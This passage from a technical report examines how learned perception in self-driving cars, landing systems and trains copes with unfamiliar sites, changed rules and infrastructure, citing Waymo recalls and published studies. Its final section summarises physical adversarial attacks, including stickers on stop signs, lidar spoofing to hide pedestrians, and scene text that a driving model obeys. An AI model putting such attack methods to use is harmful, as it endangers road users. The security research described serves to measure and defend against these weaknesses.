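| 10,000 synthetic | 199 | 59.0 |
| Both | 199 | 65.3 |

A detector trained only on synthetic images did as well as one trained on real images, but it needed ten times as many images and airports. It had also been pretrained on real everyday photographs. The most useful result is the gain of nearly 7 points from combining real and synthetic images. Synthetic images helped even more at night. The detector trained only on real daytime images scored 15.2 on night scenes, while the one trained on both real and synthetic images, including synthetic night scenes, scored 43.4.

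The 200 test images come from eight airports, and images from the same airport look much alike, so having many images of each adds little variety. If the score at one airport changed by 20 points, the average would change by 2.5. The labels for the real images were calculated from satellite positioning and contain errors that probably lower every score. Like the LARD study, this one reports no score for familiar airports, so the effect of moving to a new real airport is unclear.

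The FAA-sponsored study *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) develops safety arguments for a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline after touchdown. The system gets the strictest assurance level because a failure could be catastrophic. The example network was trained on about 179,000 images, all of one simulated runway at Grant County International Airport in Washington State. One runway may be enough for a study of how to structure a safety case. But the study doesn't address new airports. Its examples of unfamiliar input are changes to sensors and processors, and a second runway would belong on that list too.

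### What a train has to detect, and how far ahead

A train's perception software first has to find the rails and follow the train's track through the switches. It then works out the space the train needs on either side and above, detects people, vehicles and other objects, and checks whether any of them is in that space or about to enter it. If the train also reads lineside signals, the software has to find each signal, work out which track it applies to and recognise its lights.

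*Improving autonomous object detection systems for trains*, CORDIS's summary of the EU research project SMART2, explains that a train can avoid a collision only by stopping completely. The train therefore has to detect an obstacle from farther away than its stopping distance. That distance is about 690 m from 120 km/h, as calculated earlier, and over 1,200 m from 160 km/h with the same braking.

Through the 6 mm car lens in the earlier example, a person 690 m away is between one and two pixels wide. Making the person 10 pixels wide requires a lens of about 41 mm, but a sensor 4,000 pixels wide then covers about 17 degrees instead of 90. On a curve with a radius of 600 m, the track leaves that view after about 170 m. A train can carry several cameras or turn one into the curve, but an embankment can still block the view. The range a detector achieves on one line may therefore be impossible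 on another.

Trials begin in sidings because trains run slowly there and can stop in a short distance. At 40 km/h, the limit for driverless trips in Deutsche Bahn's AutomatedTrain project, the braking distance is about 77 m, which is a ninth of that from 120 km/h and within the range of ordinary car cameras. Digitale Schiene Deutschland adds that the detector did not need to account for the risk of hitting other trains, because the project assumed a signalling system that keeps them apart. Results from such trips are useful evidence about stations and depots, but provide little evidence about a main line at full speed.

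### What differs between lines

Rail spacing is constant across most of a network, so software can use it to judge distance, as a landing system uses runway width. The spacing is 1,435 mm in most of Europe and 1,067 mm on most Japanese lines. If software set for 1,435 mm were used on a 1,067 mm line, it would estimate that an obstacle 500 m away was about 670 m away.

Signals differ in design and meaning. Two yellow lights on a German distant signal mean that the next main signal is at stop, but in Britain they mean that the next signal shows a single yellow and the one after that is normally red. Germany has several families of signals, partly because two separate railways ran its trains until the 1990s. Trains normally keep to the right in Germany and to the left in most of France, so approaching trains appear on opposite sides in the two countries.

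Other differences depend on the surroundings. A person a metre or two from the rails is normal at a platform but alarming in open country. Lines that draw power from a third rail may have no overhead wires or masts. Grass grows between the rails on quiet branch lines, and trees on the inside of a curve shorten the view ahead.

The German safe.trAIn project worked out how to argue that a driverless regional train can detect obstacles safely. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, list 22 concerns, some of which the project could not settle. The project could not show that it had dealt with the gap between synthetic and real images or with unreliability in rare cases. It did not address uncertainty in the model's outputs and had not yet applied methods for monitoring changes in the data during service.

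The project dismissed the possibility that the correct output for a given input could change over time, arguing that people will not evolve during a train's lifetime. That is reasonable for recognising a person, but the same distance from the track can be safe for a person on one line and dangerous on another, and a signal's meaning can change at a border.

### Rail datasets and the missing test

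Public rail data are growing from a very small base. OSDaR23 (Tagiew, Klasek and colleagues, 2023) contains 45 short sequences of camera, lidar and radar data from Hamburg. Together they cover about 154 seconds and 426 m of travel (Bätz, Klasek and colleagues, 2026, *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)*). OSDaR23's successor, OSDaR26, lasts about 29 minutes.

A newer dataset from Deutsche Bahn's infrastructure company has 88 minutes of labelled recordings from Hamburg and Berlin. Diotallevi, Gudiño and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail Vehicles*, count over 7 million labels in it. Many mark the same object in successive frames and in several sensors, so the total is a poor measure of variety. About 55 of the 88 minutes come from one 23 km stretch of a Hamburg commuter line, and about 0.16% of the labels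 mark animals.

RailSem19 has 8,500 camera images from 38 countries, but apart from the rails, it labels only a few objects per image. Researchers have separate French and German datasets for railway signals.

Bätz and colleagues have come closest to testing on an unfamiliar line. They gathered 2,500 images from OSDaR recordings, unpublished recordings and YouTube videos, and split them by location so that training and test images come from different places. The table gives the average precision of the DINO-DETR detector, first trained only on everyday photographs and then also on their railway images. A predicted box had to overlap the true one by at least half to count as correct.

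| Object | Everyday photographs | Railway images added |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 54.5 | 71.2 |
| Train | 34.7 | 48.4 |
| Road vehicle | 31.5 | 45.5 |
| Signal | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| Bicycle | 11.2 | 15.3 |
| Mast for overhead wires | 0.0 | 51.7 |

Training on railway images improved detection even of people and cars, which the detector had already learned from everyday photographs. The score for masts started at zero because the everyday photographs had no label for them. For signals, the detector initially used its traffic-light class. Even the best scores are low for a safety function. Across all classes and stricter overlap requirements, the detector scored 39.6 on the easiest objects, which were mostly visible and covered at least 2,500 pixels, far more than a person at braking distance would cover.

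Track detection seems to transfer well from one dataset to another. The track detector YOLinO scored 55.7 on the new test images after training only on RailSem19, and 55.3 after training only on the benchmark's own images. RailSem19 has more than five times as many training images, which may have compensated for any difference in location.

Training on RailSem19 did not transfer to recognising low plants between the rails. The DeepLabV3+ model scored 0.1 out of 100 on these plants after further training on RailSem19 and 39.9 after training on the new images. RailSem19 usually labels areas with such plants as track, so the model had learned to do the same.

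Bätz and colleagues do not test the same detector on familiar places, so their scores cannot show how much its performance drops on a new line. Measuring that drop would require testing one detector on recordings from both a familiar and an unfamiliar line, made with the same sensors and labelled by the same rules. No such test appears to have been published for trains.

### Approving one site at a time

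If runways and railway lines are finite in number and charted, a regulator could approve a system for each one separately. This has good precedents, since train drivers have to learn a route before they drive it alone, and inspectors check radio landing aids at each runway. Daedalean's system already gives no guidance for a runway that is missing from its database, so an approved list would be easy to enforce. The Florida results also support this approach, because errors were much smaller on runways that the network had learned.

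A first visit to an airport to collect training images takes a manageable amount of work. Daedalean recorded 25 training approaches on one runway in Florida. At the rate of its data flights there, 25 approaches take just under four hours and produce 13,500 images. Labelling every image at 20 seconds each would take 75 hours, but neighbouring frames are so similar that labelling one in ten might be enough, which would take about a day. Covering the nearly 980 runways in the LARD project this way would take some 3,700 flight hours and four working years of labelling. An aircraft maker could manage this for large airports, but it would be harder to justify for small aircraft, which could use any of roughly 5,000 public airports in the United States alone.

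Repeated testing takes more work than the first visit to an airport. If the system fails at one airport and the maker retrains the network, its behaviour can change at all the others. The maker can test the retrained network on stored images from every approved runway with little effort, but a new camera requires new recordings. A site can also change after approval, for instance when the airport moves its lights or repaints its markings.

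A list of approved runways is least useful in an emergency. Paul and colleagues cite pilot incapacitation as a reason for automatic landing, and an aircraft in that situation may need the nearest runway, whether or not it is on the list. A closure can similarly divert a train to a line that isn't approved, but this is less serious because the train can stop and wait for a driver who knows the route.

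When a detector is approved one railway line at a time, the operator can measure its false alarms on each line with little manual review. The operator runs the detector in shadow mode on ordinary services and has people check only the moments when it raises an alarm. The track is clear on most trips, so nearly all the alarms will be false.

Missed obstacles are much harder to measure, because a train may run for months without meeting an obstacle. Labelling more recordings won't solve this. At the peak rate that Diotallevi and colleagues report, 140,000 labels a week, labelling their 88 minutes of recordings would take 50 weeks, and the labelled data would still contain few real obstacles on the track. An operator can close a line and place dummies on it, but could hardly do so on every line and in every season.

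*OSDaR-AR* (2026) offers a cheaper method, which inserts a virtual person, rock, fallen tree, cow, horse or elephant into the camera and lidar data of three Hamburg recordings. An operator could insert the same virtual obstacle into recordings from every line it serves and compare how often the detector misses it. But the comparison would be reliable only if detectors respond to virtual obstacles as they do to real ones, and safe.trAIn could not show that for synthetic data.

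## Changed procedures, rules and infrastructure

Approval for a city, runway or railway line depends on recordings made there at one time. A year later, a road crew may have closed a lane, an airport may have fitted different lamps, or a parliament may have lowered a speed limit, while the model keeps the weights it had at approval. The operator can also cause a shift by using the vehicle differently, for example by sending robotaxis onto motorways.

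### Changes by others and by the operator

| Change | Who makes it | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Cones close a motorway lane | Road authority | Covariate shift for the detector, concept shift for software that relies on a stored map |
| The default speed limit falls on streets without limit signs | Legislature | Concept shift |
| Some cars carry turquoise lamps to show that they are driving themselves | Carmakers | Label shift, with a new class |
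| A police officer waves traffic through a red light | Emergency services | Concept shift for software that considers only the light |
| Robotaxis start using motorways | Operator | Covariate shift |
| An aircraft flies steeper approaches | Operator | Covariate shift |
| A robotaxi service starts running all night | Operator | Covariate shift, through exposure |

In September 2023, Wales lowered the default speed limit on streets with street lights from 30 to 20 mph, a real example of the change imagined in the first section. A camera could not have detected the change on a street without limit signs. A closed motorway lane is easier to detect because a good detector can find the cones. But a planner that takes its lanes from a stored map will still treat the closed lane as open.

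An operator chooses when to change its own service, so it can collect recordings first. It may still underestimate the change, because the vehicle and the software stay the same. For example, a car braking gently, at 3 m/s², needs about 21 m to stop from 25 mph (40 km/h) and 140 m from 65 mph (105 km/h). In images from a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a traffic cone 0.7 m tall is 67 pixels tall at 21 m and 10 pixels tall at 140 m. A detector that finds every cone on city streets may therefore find them too late on a motorway.

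A runway looks about 1.8 times as long relative to its width on a 5.5-degree approach as on a 3-degree one, and the LARD tests showed that a detector can miss many runways seen from unfamiliar positions. Extending a service's operating hours has a smaller effect. If the Toronto robotaxi service in the earlier example ran all night, the share of its hours in darkness in late December would rise from 44% to 63%, and the detector's miss rate would rise from 3.2% to 4.1%.

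### Closed motorway lanes

Waymo opened motorway rides to the public in November 2025, and the following spring some of its cars drove into roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed, lists 13 cases. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April passed signs for closed ramps and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had taken measures to improve how its cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into motorway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted motorway driving again, and on 8 June it decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles that could operate on motorways without a driver.

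The problem arose from changes by both the road authority and the operator, because the closures mattered only once Waymo had put its cars on those roads. Seven cases in one day also show a risk of running the same software in every car. The same error can recur in each car that arrives until somebody intervenes, whereas people who misread a row of cones do so in different ways.

Waymo's filing attributes the May cases to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, a planning error, "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone, a perception error. Because of the "and/or", the filing does not show how many of the seven cars had each error. In Phoenix the cars "did not recognize" the closure signs, which suggests a perception error, but the phrase could also cover signs that the detector found and later software ignored.

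Engineers with the recordings can tell perception errors from planning errors by replaying each case and giving the planner a correct list of cones and closed lanes. If the simulated car still enters the closed lane, the planner is at fault; otherwise, the original error was in perception. In a separate Waymo recall, cars on faster roads could slow without stopping after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Because the cars had detected the water, this was a planning error.

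Waymo's remedy for the roadworks problem addresses both possible causes. On 16 June, Waymo began installing software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more appropriate priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned zones better and let remote staff help cars that have entered one. It resumed motorway driving on 25 June, and every affected vehicle had the software by 29 June. The filing gives no detection rates from before or after the update, so the size of the improvement is unknown. There is reason for caution, because a month after the April measures, cars entered another construction zone by a different route.

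### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. Neither the law nor the buses had changed when, on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and along its left side, near children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the agency's investigation, describes the manoeuvre.

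Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed by Waymo, a Waymo software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

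These were prediction and planning errors, since the cars had detected the buses and were stopping or had already stopped. The existing feature for priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour before. It failed when it received different predictions, which amounts to a covariate shift between two parts of the same system. An engineer who tested only the new prediction software might have found it more accurate than the old one and still missed the problem.

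Road testing in summer would probably not have revealed the error, because few school buses run during the holidays. Even in term time, the behaviour was rare per mile. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to it, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, when its fleet was driving about two million miles a week. This works out to roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. The behaviour must have occurred more often than that, because a citation requires a camera or a police officer.

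Waymo updated its software between 5 and 17 November so that its cars no longer prioritize clearing the way for other vehicles over waiting for a school bus. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. But incidents continued, and by mid-January the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The district asked Waymo to stop operating on school-day mornings and afternoons.

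One of the later incidents had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board gives its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, in clear daylight, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent remote staff a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other cars also passed the bus.

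The employee's wrong answer let the car proceed, but the findings do not explain why the software requested confirmation. It may have had low confidence in its reading of the lights, which would be a perception problem, or Waymo may have required confirmation at every school bus. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports a statement from Waymo that it had collected data with the district on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests that Waymo's engineers were looking at perception as well as planning.

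On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall remedy was adequate. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays.

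### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Waymo had designed its software to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the car sometimes requests confirmation first. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on one Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). So many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in already congested streets.

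Such a backlog can form quite suddenly:

backlog = (requests per minute − answers per minute) × minutes

Suppose the staff can answer 100 requests a minute. The queue stays short at 90 requests a minute, but at 120 it grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes six minutes to reach the front. Testing one car at one dark junction would not reveal this delay, because it depends on how many other cars are sending requests.

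Dark signals were therefore familiar but occurred at a new frequency, which makes this mainly a label shift. Fleet growth also contributed. Waymo had set up its confirmation procedure during early deployment, and the procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. Police officers also directed traffic at some junctions, where the right response was to follow the officer instead of treating the junction as a four-way stop.

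In its account, Waymo does not say whether perception or planning caused the delays. Some requests may have come from uncertain perception, because a dark signal can look much like one hidden by glare or a dirty lens. Others may have come from a planner that could not determine whose turn it was.

Waymo paused the service during the power cut, directed its cars to park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began sending cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also began revising the confirmation procedure to suit a larger fleet. Information about a power cut supports interpreting an unlit signal as switched off. The benefit depends on the information being correct for each street, because where the power is still on, a signal that looks unlit may be red but hidden by glare.

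### Approach lights that infrared cameras can't see

Aviation has longer experience of changes in the environment in which approved equipment operates. The equipment in the following cases did not use machine learning, but a learned system that relied on the same lights, radio signals or markings would have faced the same changes.

An enhanced flight vision system (EFVS) gives pilots a sensor picture of the runway, usually from an infrared camera. Pilots can use it to continue an approach in poor visibility if the required lights and other features appear in the picture. An incandescent filament reaches about 2,800 K and emits most strongly near 1 micrometre, just beyond visible light. LEDs emit almost no infrared, so when an airport replaces incandescent approach lights with LEDs, the lights stay bright to the eye but fade from the infrared picture. This would be covariate shift for a network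 trained on infrared images of the old lamps, because the runway is in the same place but its most conspicuous feature is missing from the images.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew of this problem long before it changed its approach lights. A 2007 US law required the country to phase out incandescent bulbs. In February 2011, FAA's *InFO 11004* (2011) warned operators that these vision systems do not sense LEDs and that "random installations" were already appearing at airports. Approach lights were still exempt, and the agency was working with an industry committee on a technical solution. The FAA began converting the most common type of approach light only in early 2024. By September 2025, it had converted 28 of 1,032 systems and expected the whole job to take six to eight years, according to FAA's *Vision* (2025), a newsletter for EFVS users. At the pace of the first 18 months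 or so, the job would take about 55 years.

Manufacturers had enough warning to respond. They were developing new sensors by June 2022, according to the FAA's *EFVS Quarterly* (2022), and Carey reports in *LED Switch Could Make Vision Credit 'Irrelevant'* that Universal Avionics now says its multispectral camera detects LEDs. Aircraft owners with older cameras have fewer options. According to the NBAA (2025), the American business aviation association, Savannah and Las Vegas have fitted infrared emitters to the LED approach lights of certain runways, and the FAA advises pilots who lose the camera image to abandon the approach unless they have other adequate visual references. The FAA has no plans to put infrared emitters in its own LED lamps.

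Pilots learned of the general problem long before they learned which runways had changed. In 2019, FAA staff discussed a proposal to mark LEDs on charts, but FAA's *Vision* (2024) shows that the agency was still looking for a way to tell pilots where the new lights were as the conversion began. Chart remarks at first showed only that an airport had LED approach lights, and started identifying the runway in mid-April 2025, according to FAA's *EFVS Newsletter March 2025* (2025). By July 2026, the agency was also publishing a list of upcoming conversion sites in FAA's *Vision* (2026). Pilots need to know the runway when choosing a destination in fog, although a camera maker can design a new sensor without knowing which airport will change next.

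### Phone signals beside the altimeter band

A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height by sending radio waves to the ground and detecting the faint echo. Automatic landing systems raise the nose and reduce power based on that height. The altimeters work between 4.2 and 4.4 GHz, and for decades the neighbouring frequencies carried only weak signals, mostly from satellites. In early 2020, the US Federal Communications Commission opened 3.7 to 3.98 GHz to powerful mobile phone transmitters. Their signals can drown out the echo and make the altimeter give a wrong height or none.

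Aviation companies had warned of interference since at least 2017, according to Aviation Today's *New FAA Policy Limits Use of Automatic Landing, RNP at Airports* (2021). In April 2020, after the FCC's decision, the standards body RTCA formed a task force that included altimeter makers. The task force found "a major risk" of harmful interference to altimeters on all types of civil aircraft (Federal Register, 2021). In December 2021 the FAA restricted landings and other operations that depend on the altimeter, partly because it had no information showing that altimeters were not susceptible (FAA, 2021). It therefore treated an untested condition as unsafe rather than assuming that old test results still applied.

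The makers had been warned, but the frequency change and the equipment change were not scheduled together. Phone companies had to delay full power near airports for more than a year, and many airlines had to modify their altimeters. The FAA's *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026) addresses the next expansion of phone services, up to 4.14 GHz. By 30 December 2030, one day before those services may begin, large airlines must fit altimeters that tolerate the new signals. Other operators have until October 2034. The FAA estimates the total cost at $4.8 to $7.1 billion.

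One commenter on the draft rule objected that no systemic interference had occurred and that existing restrictions were enough. The lack of incidents is weak evidence about full-power signals, because phone companies have voluntarily limited their transmitters, a commitment that lasts only until January 2028. Similarly, a clean safety record for vehicles that use learned systems does not show how well they would perform in conditions their operator has kept them out of.

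### Runways that change number

A runway's number is its magnetic heading, rounded to the nearest ten degrees and written without the final zero. A heading of 184 degrees gives runway 18. Magnetic north moves, so a runway's magnetic heading slowly changes, and at 186 degrees the number becomes 19. Tampa International Airport renumbered its main runway from 18R to 19R in 2011 for this reason.

A landing system that calculates its position from the runway's corners is unaffected by a change in the runway's number. A system that reads the number to confirm that it has found the right runway could reject that runway until its database is updated. This is a mild concept shift, because the correct label for the same runway has changed. If the airport repaints the number before or after the database is updated, the two will not match in the meantime, even though neither the camera nor the network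 has failed.

Runway renumbering is the easiest of the aviation changes to plan for. If a runway's magnetic heading moves by a tenth of a degree a year, a change of two degrees takes 20 years, and scientists publish forecasts of the magnetic field. Aviation authorities also announce changes to runways and procedures in advance and bring them into force on fixed international dates 28 days apart, which chart and database makers work to. The maker of a machine learning model that reads runway numbers could use the same announcements, if someone there knows that these changes affect the product.

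### Notice of changes on roads and railways

Road changes are not published on a calendar as orderly as aviation's. American road agencies can publish roadworks in a common data format, the Work Zone Data Exchange, but taking part is voluntary. The closures in Phoenix were planned, so the road authority knew of them beforehand. Waymo did not state in its filing whether it had the schedule or whether its cars failed to use it. Even a complete schedule would sometimes be wrong, because crews start late and move cones during the night.

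New traffic laws normally have a published start date, which gives manufacturers time to change the software and test it. A power cut happens without notice, but the electricity company usually knows of it within minutes and can pass the information on. An accident or a burst water main may happen without any warning, so the car has to recognise the change with its own sensors.

Railways announce temporary speed restrictions in advance and usually mark them with boards beside the track. On lines with in-cab signalling, a control computer sends them to the train. On the Cambrian Coast line in Wales in October 2017, that computer stopped sending several restrictions after a restart, while the control centre's display wrongly showed them as active. One train approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where a temporary limit of 30 km/h was meant to give people at the crossing enough warning. The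 equipment was conventional, and the railway had planned the restrictions itself. A learned camera system could not have detected the error, because the track looked the same at either speed limit.

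## Deliberate manipulation of what vehicles see

In a physical adversarial attack, somebody deliberately changes the scene, or the signals reaching a sensor, to cause a perception error. Most such attacks are covariate shifts because the correct label stays the same. A stop sign with a few stickers on it, for example, still means stop. These shifts differ from those caused by fog, worn lenses or unfamiliar streets because the attacker picks inputs that the model gets wrong.

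### Average loss and worst-case loss

An ordinary test estimates the average loss:

average loss = average over (x, y) from P of L(f(x), y)

Here f(x) is the model's output for input x, y is the right answer, P is the distribution of conditions, and the loss L is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. An attacker can also apply any change δ from a permitted set S, and picks the most harmful one:

worst-case loss = average over (x, y) from P of [maximum over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y)]

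A claim that a model is robust means little unless it specifies the set S of manipulations considered, which might contain all stickers that cover up to a tenth of a sign.

Suppose a sign-recognition model misreads stop signs under one in 1,000 random arrangements of stickers. If vandals put random stickers on 1% of stop signs, the stickers cause errors at one sign in 100,000. An attacker who can test random arrangements on a copy of the model has a 63% chance of finding a harmful one within 1,000 tries, and can then put it on a sign at a busy junction. The average error rate across all signs hardly changes, but every passing car that runs the same software may make the same mistake.

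Attackers can also choose when to act. Pedestrian detectors tend to do worse at night, so an attacker who waits until dark faces a weaker detector before changing anything in the scene. But attackers cannot control the sun, the car's speed or the viewing angle, so a sticker has to work under most of the conditions in which cars will see it.

Unlike fog, an attacker can adapt when a developer retrains a detector, so good results against last year's attacks are weak evidence about next year's. Testing also can't establish the worst case, because a more thorough search might find a worse attack. *ReasonBreak* (2026) describes two tests that alter the text a driving model receives. One searches for harmful alterations, and the other makes a single random alteration each time the model runs, which is closer to an ordinary fault.

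### The main kinds of attack

| Method | What the attacker changes | Possible error | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered signs and markings | The surface of a sign or road | Missed or misread sign, wrong lane position | Distance, angle and light vary |
| Projected or displayed images | A lit surface or an advertising panel | Ghost object, hidden pedestrian | Daylight, limited viewing positions |
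| Light aimed at a camera | The light entering the lens | Saturated pixels, missed objects | Aiming at a moving lens |
| Interference with lidar | The echoes the sensor receives | Ghost obstacle, missing obstacle | Following a moving car |
| Text in the scene | Words on a sign or poster | The model obeys the words | Affects only models that interpret text |

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on attacks and defences for cars, ground robots and drones, including attacks that use false satellite positioning signals, sound that disturbs motion sensors, and solid objects shaped so that detectors overlook them. They found that many attacks lose accuracy outside the laboratory, because weather and lighting interfere and the attacker rarely knows the exact sensors and software in the car.

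### Stickers on stop signs

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. In 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car, the targeted classifier output the wrong label they had chosen. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* reports that in one stationary test it classified the sign as a 45 mph speed limit.

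Other researchers soon disputed what this meant for cars, which need a detector to find the sign as well as a classifier to name it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that altered stop signs did not fool standard detectors at the time, and the 2019 review also concluded that such signs were not yet dangerous to detectors. However, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving.

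In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study for the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They rebuilt three published attacks meant to hide signs, designing each against two publicly available detectors without access to the cars' software. On research models, the rebuilt attacks worked about as well as the originals or better, so poor copies are unlikely to explain the attacks' failures on the cars.

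The researchers drove each car towards the altered signs three times per combination, at 5 mph (8 km/h), on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. All four cars recognised the unaltered signs in every run.

| Car | Sign | Remembers a sign it has seen | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
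| C4 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed in all three runs, and in the other two it succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks on models they were not designed for. Some of the 28 might still succeed occasionally, because an attack that works half the time has a 12.5% chance of failing three times in a row.

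The 6.7% is an average over attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works. For C2 and stop signs, the worst-case success rate was 100%, even though the researchers knew nothing about the car's software. Anyone who can rent the same car model can test which attack works on it. None of the six attacks worked on the other four pairs of car and sign, which is reassuring, but an untested attack still could.

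### What memory does to an attack

In a separate test, Wang, Xie and colleagues displayed a sign to each of the four cars for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars (C2, C3 and C4) still responded as if the sign were there, and cleared it from memory only after passing its position.

To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed every time the car could detect the sign. To create a false sign, it has to succeed only once. If there are n independent chances and the attack succeeds in each with probability p:

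chance of hiding a sign = pⁿ

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of success in each of five frames, and the vehicle remembers any sign it detects. The chance of hiding a real sign is 3%, because the attack must succeed in every frame, while the chance of creating a false one is 97%, because one success is enough. These figures treat the frames as independent, but successive frames look alike, so the true gap is probably smaller. When Wang, Xie and colleagues recalculated earlier results with memory included, the success rates of some attacks fell from a reported 50 to 90% to 6.6% or less, even though those attackers had full access to the model.

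Memory cannot fully explain why attacks failed on production cars, because all six attacks on C1 failed even though it had no memory for stop signs. The two attacks that succeeded against C2 did so despite its memory, so they must have hidden the sign throughout the approach.

The low test speed may also have helped the cars detect the sign. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m, but at 35 mph it takes only about 3 seconds and has far fewer chances to detect the sign. An attack that failed in the rooftop test might therefore succeed on a road.

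An attacker must also defeat tracking software, which follows an object from frame to frame. A tracker usually tolerates a few missed detections, so hiding a pedestrian requires an error in nearly every frame. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment on predicting other cars' movements in which sustaining an error for six frames was much harder than causing it once.

### Combining sensors

Suppose a car brakes if either its camera or its lidar detects an obstacle. An attacker must then fool both sensors to hide a real obstacle, but only one to create a false one. If the car brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle, false obstacles become harder to create and real ones easier to hide. Most fusion software combines sensor data in more complicated ways, but its designers must still trade missed obstacles against needless braking.

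Attackers can also adapt to sensor fusion. Zhang and colleagues describe objects designed to fool camera and lidar together, and lidar attacks that come to dominate the combined result. However, only 4 of the 59 attacks on detection or positioning in their survey had been tested against fusion, so high success rates against single sensors are weak evidence of how well attacks would work on cars that carry several. Planning software can also tolerate some perception errors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused over 70% misdetection had no effect on how the complete system drove.

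### Lidar attacks at 60 km/h

Laser light from another source can add false echoes to a lidar's readings or drown out real ones. Earlier tests of such attacks on moving targets had reached at most 5 km/h. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, NDSS 2025) tested them from the side of a private road, against a human-driven car travelling at up to 60 km/h. The attacks aimed to hide a pedestrian from detectors that used only lidar data.

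The table compares how often the detector missed the pedestrian with and without the attack. The attack figures are for 60 km/h. The newer lidar encodes its pulses so that it can recognise its own echoes.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Lidar without coded pulses, no attack | Same lidar, attack | Lidar with coded pulses, no attack | Same lidar, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |
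| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The attack on the lidar without coded pulses was clearly effective at almost every distance. With coded pulses, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time between 10 and 40 m even without an attack. The attack made no difference between 20 and 30 m, so the reported 50% success rate there reflects misses that would have happened anyway. Beyond 30 m, the attack caused many more misses.

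Sato and colleagues give the braking distance from 60 km/h as 20 m, not counting reaction time. If the system needs one second to detect the pedestrian and apply the brakes, the car travels another 17 m, so it has to detect the pedestrian at 37 m. The attack on the coded lidar was still effective at that distance.

The researchers also tested a vehicle driven by Autoware, an open-source driving system, using a third lidar that scans in a predictable pattern. At 5 km/h the vehicle hit an inflatable car that it had stopped for without the attack. At 15 km/h it stopped for a nonexistent wall. These tests show that lidar errors can affect braking, but they show this only at low speed and in a system that relied on lidar to detect obstacles. No test combined high speed, automated driving and a full set of sensors like that of Waymo's robotaxis.

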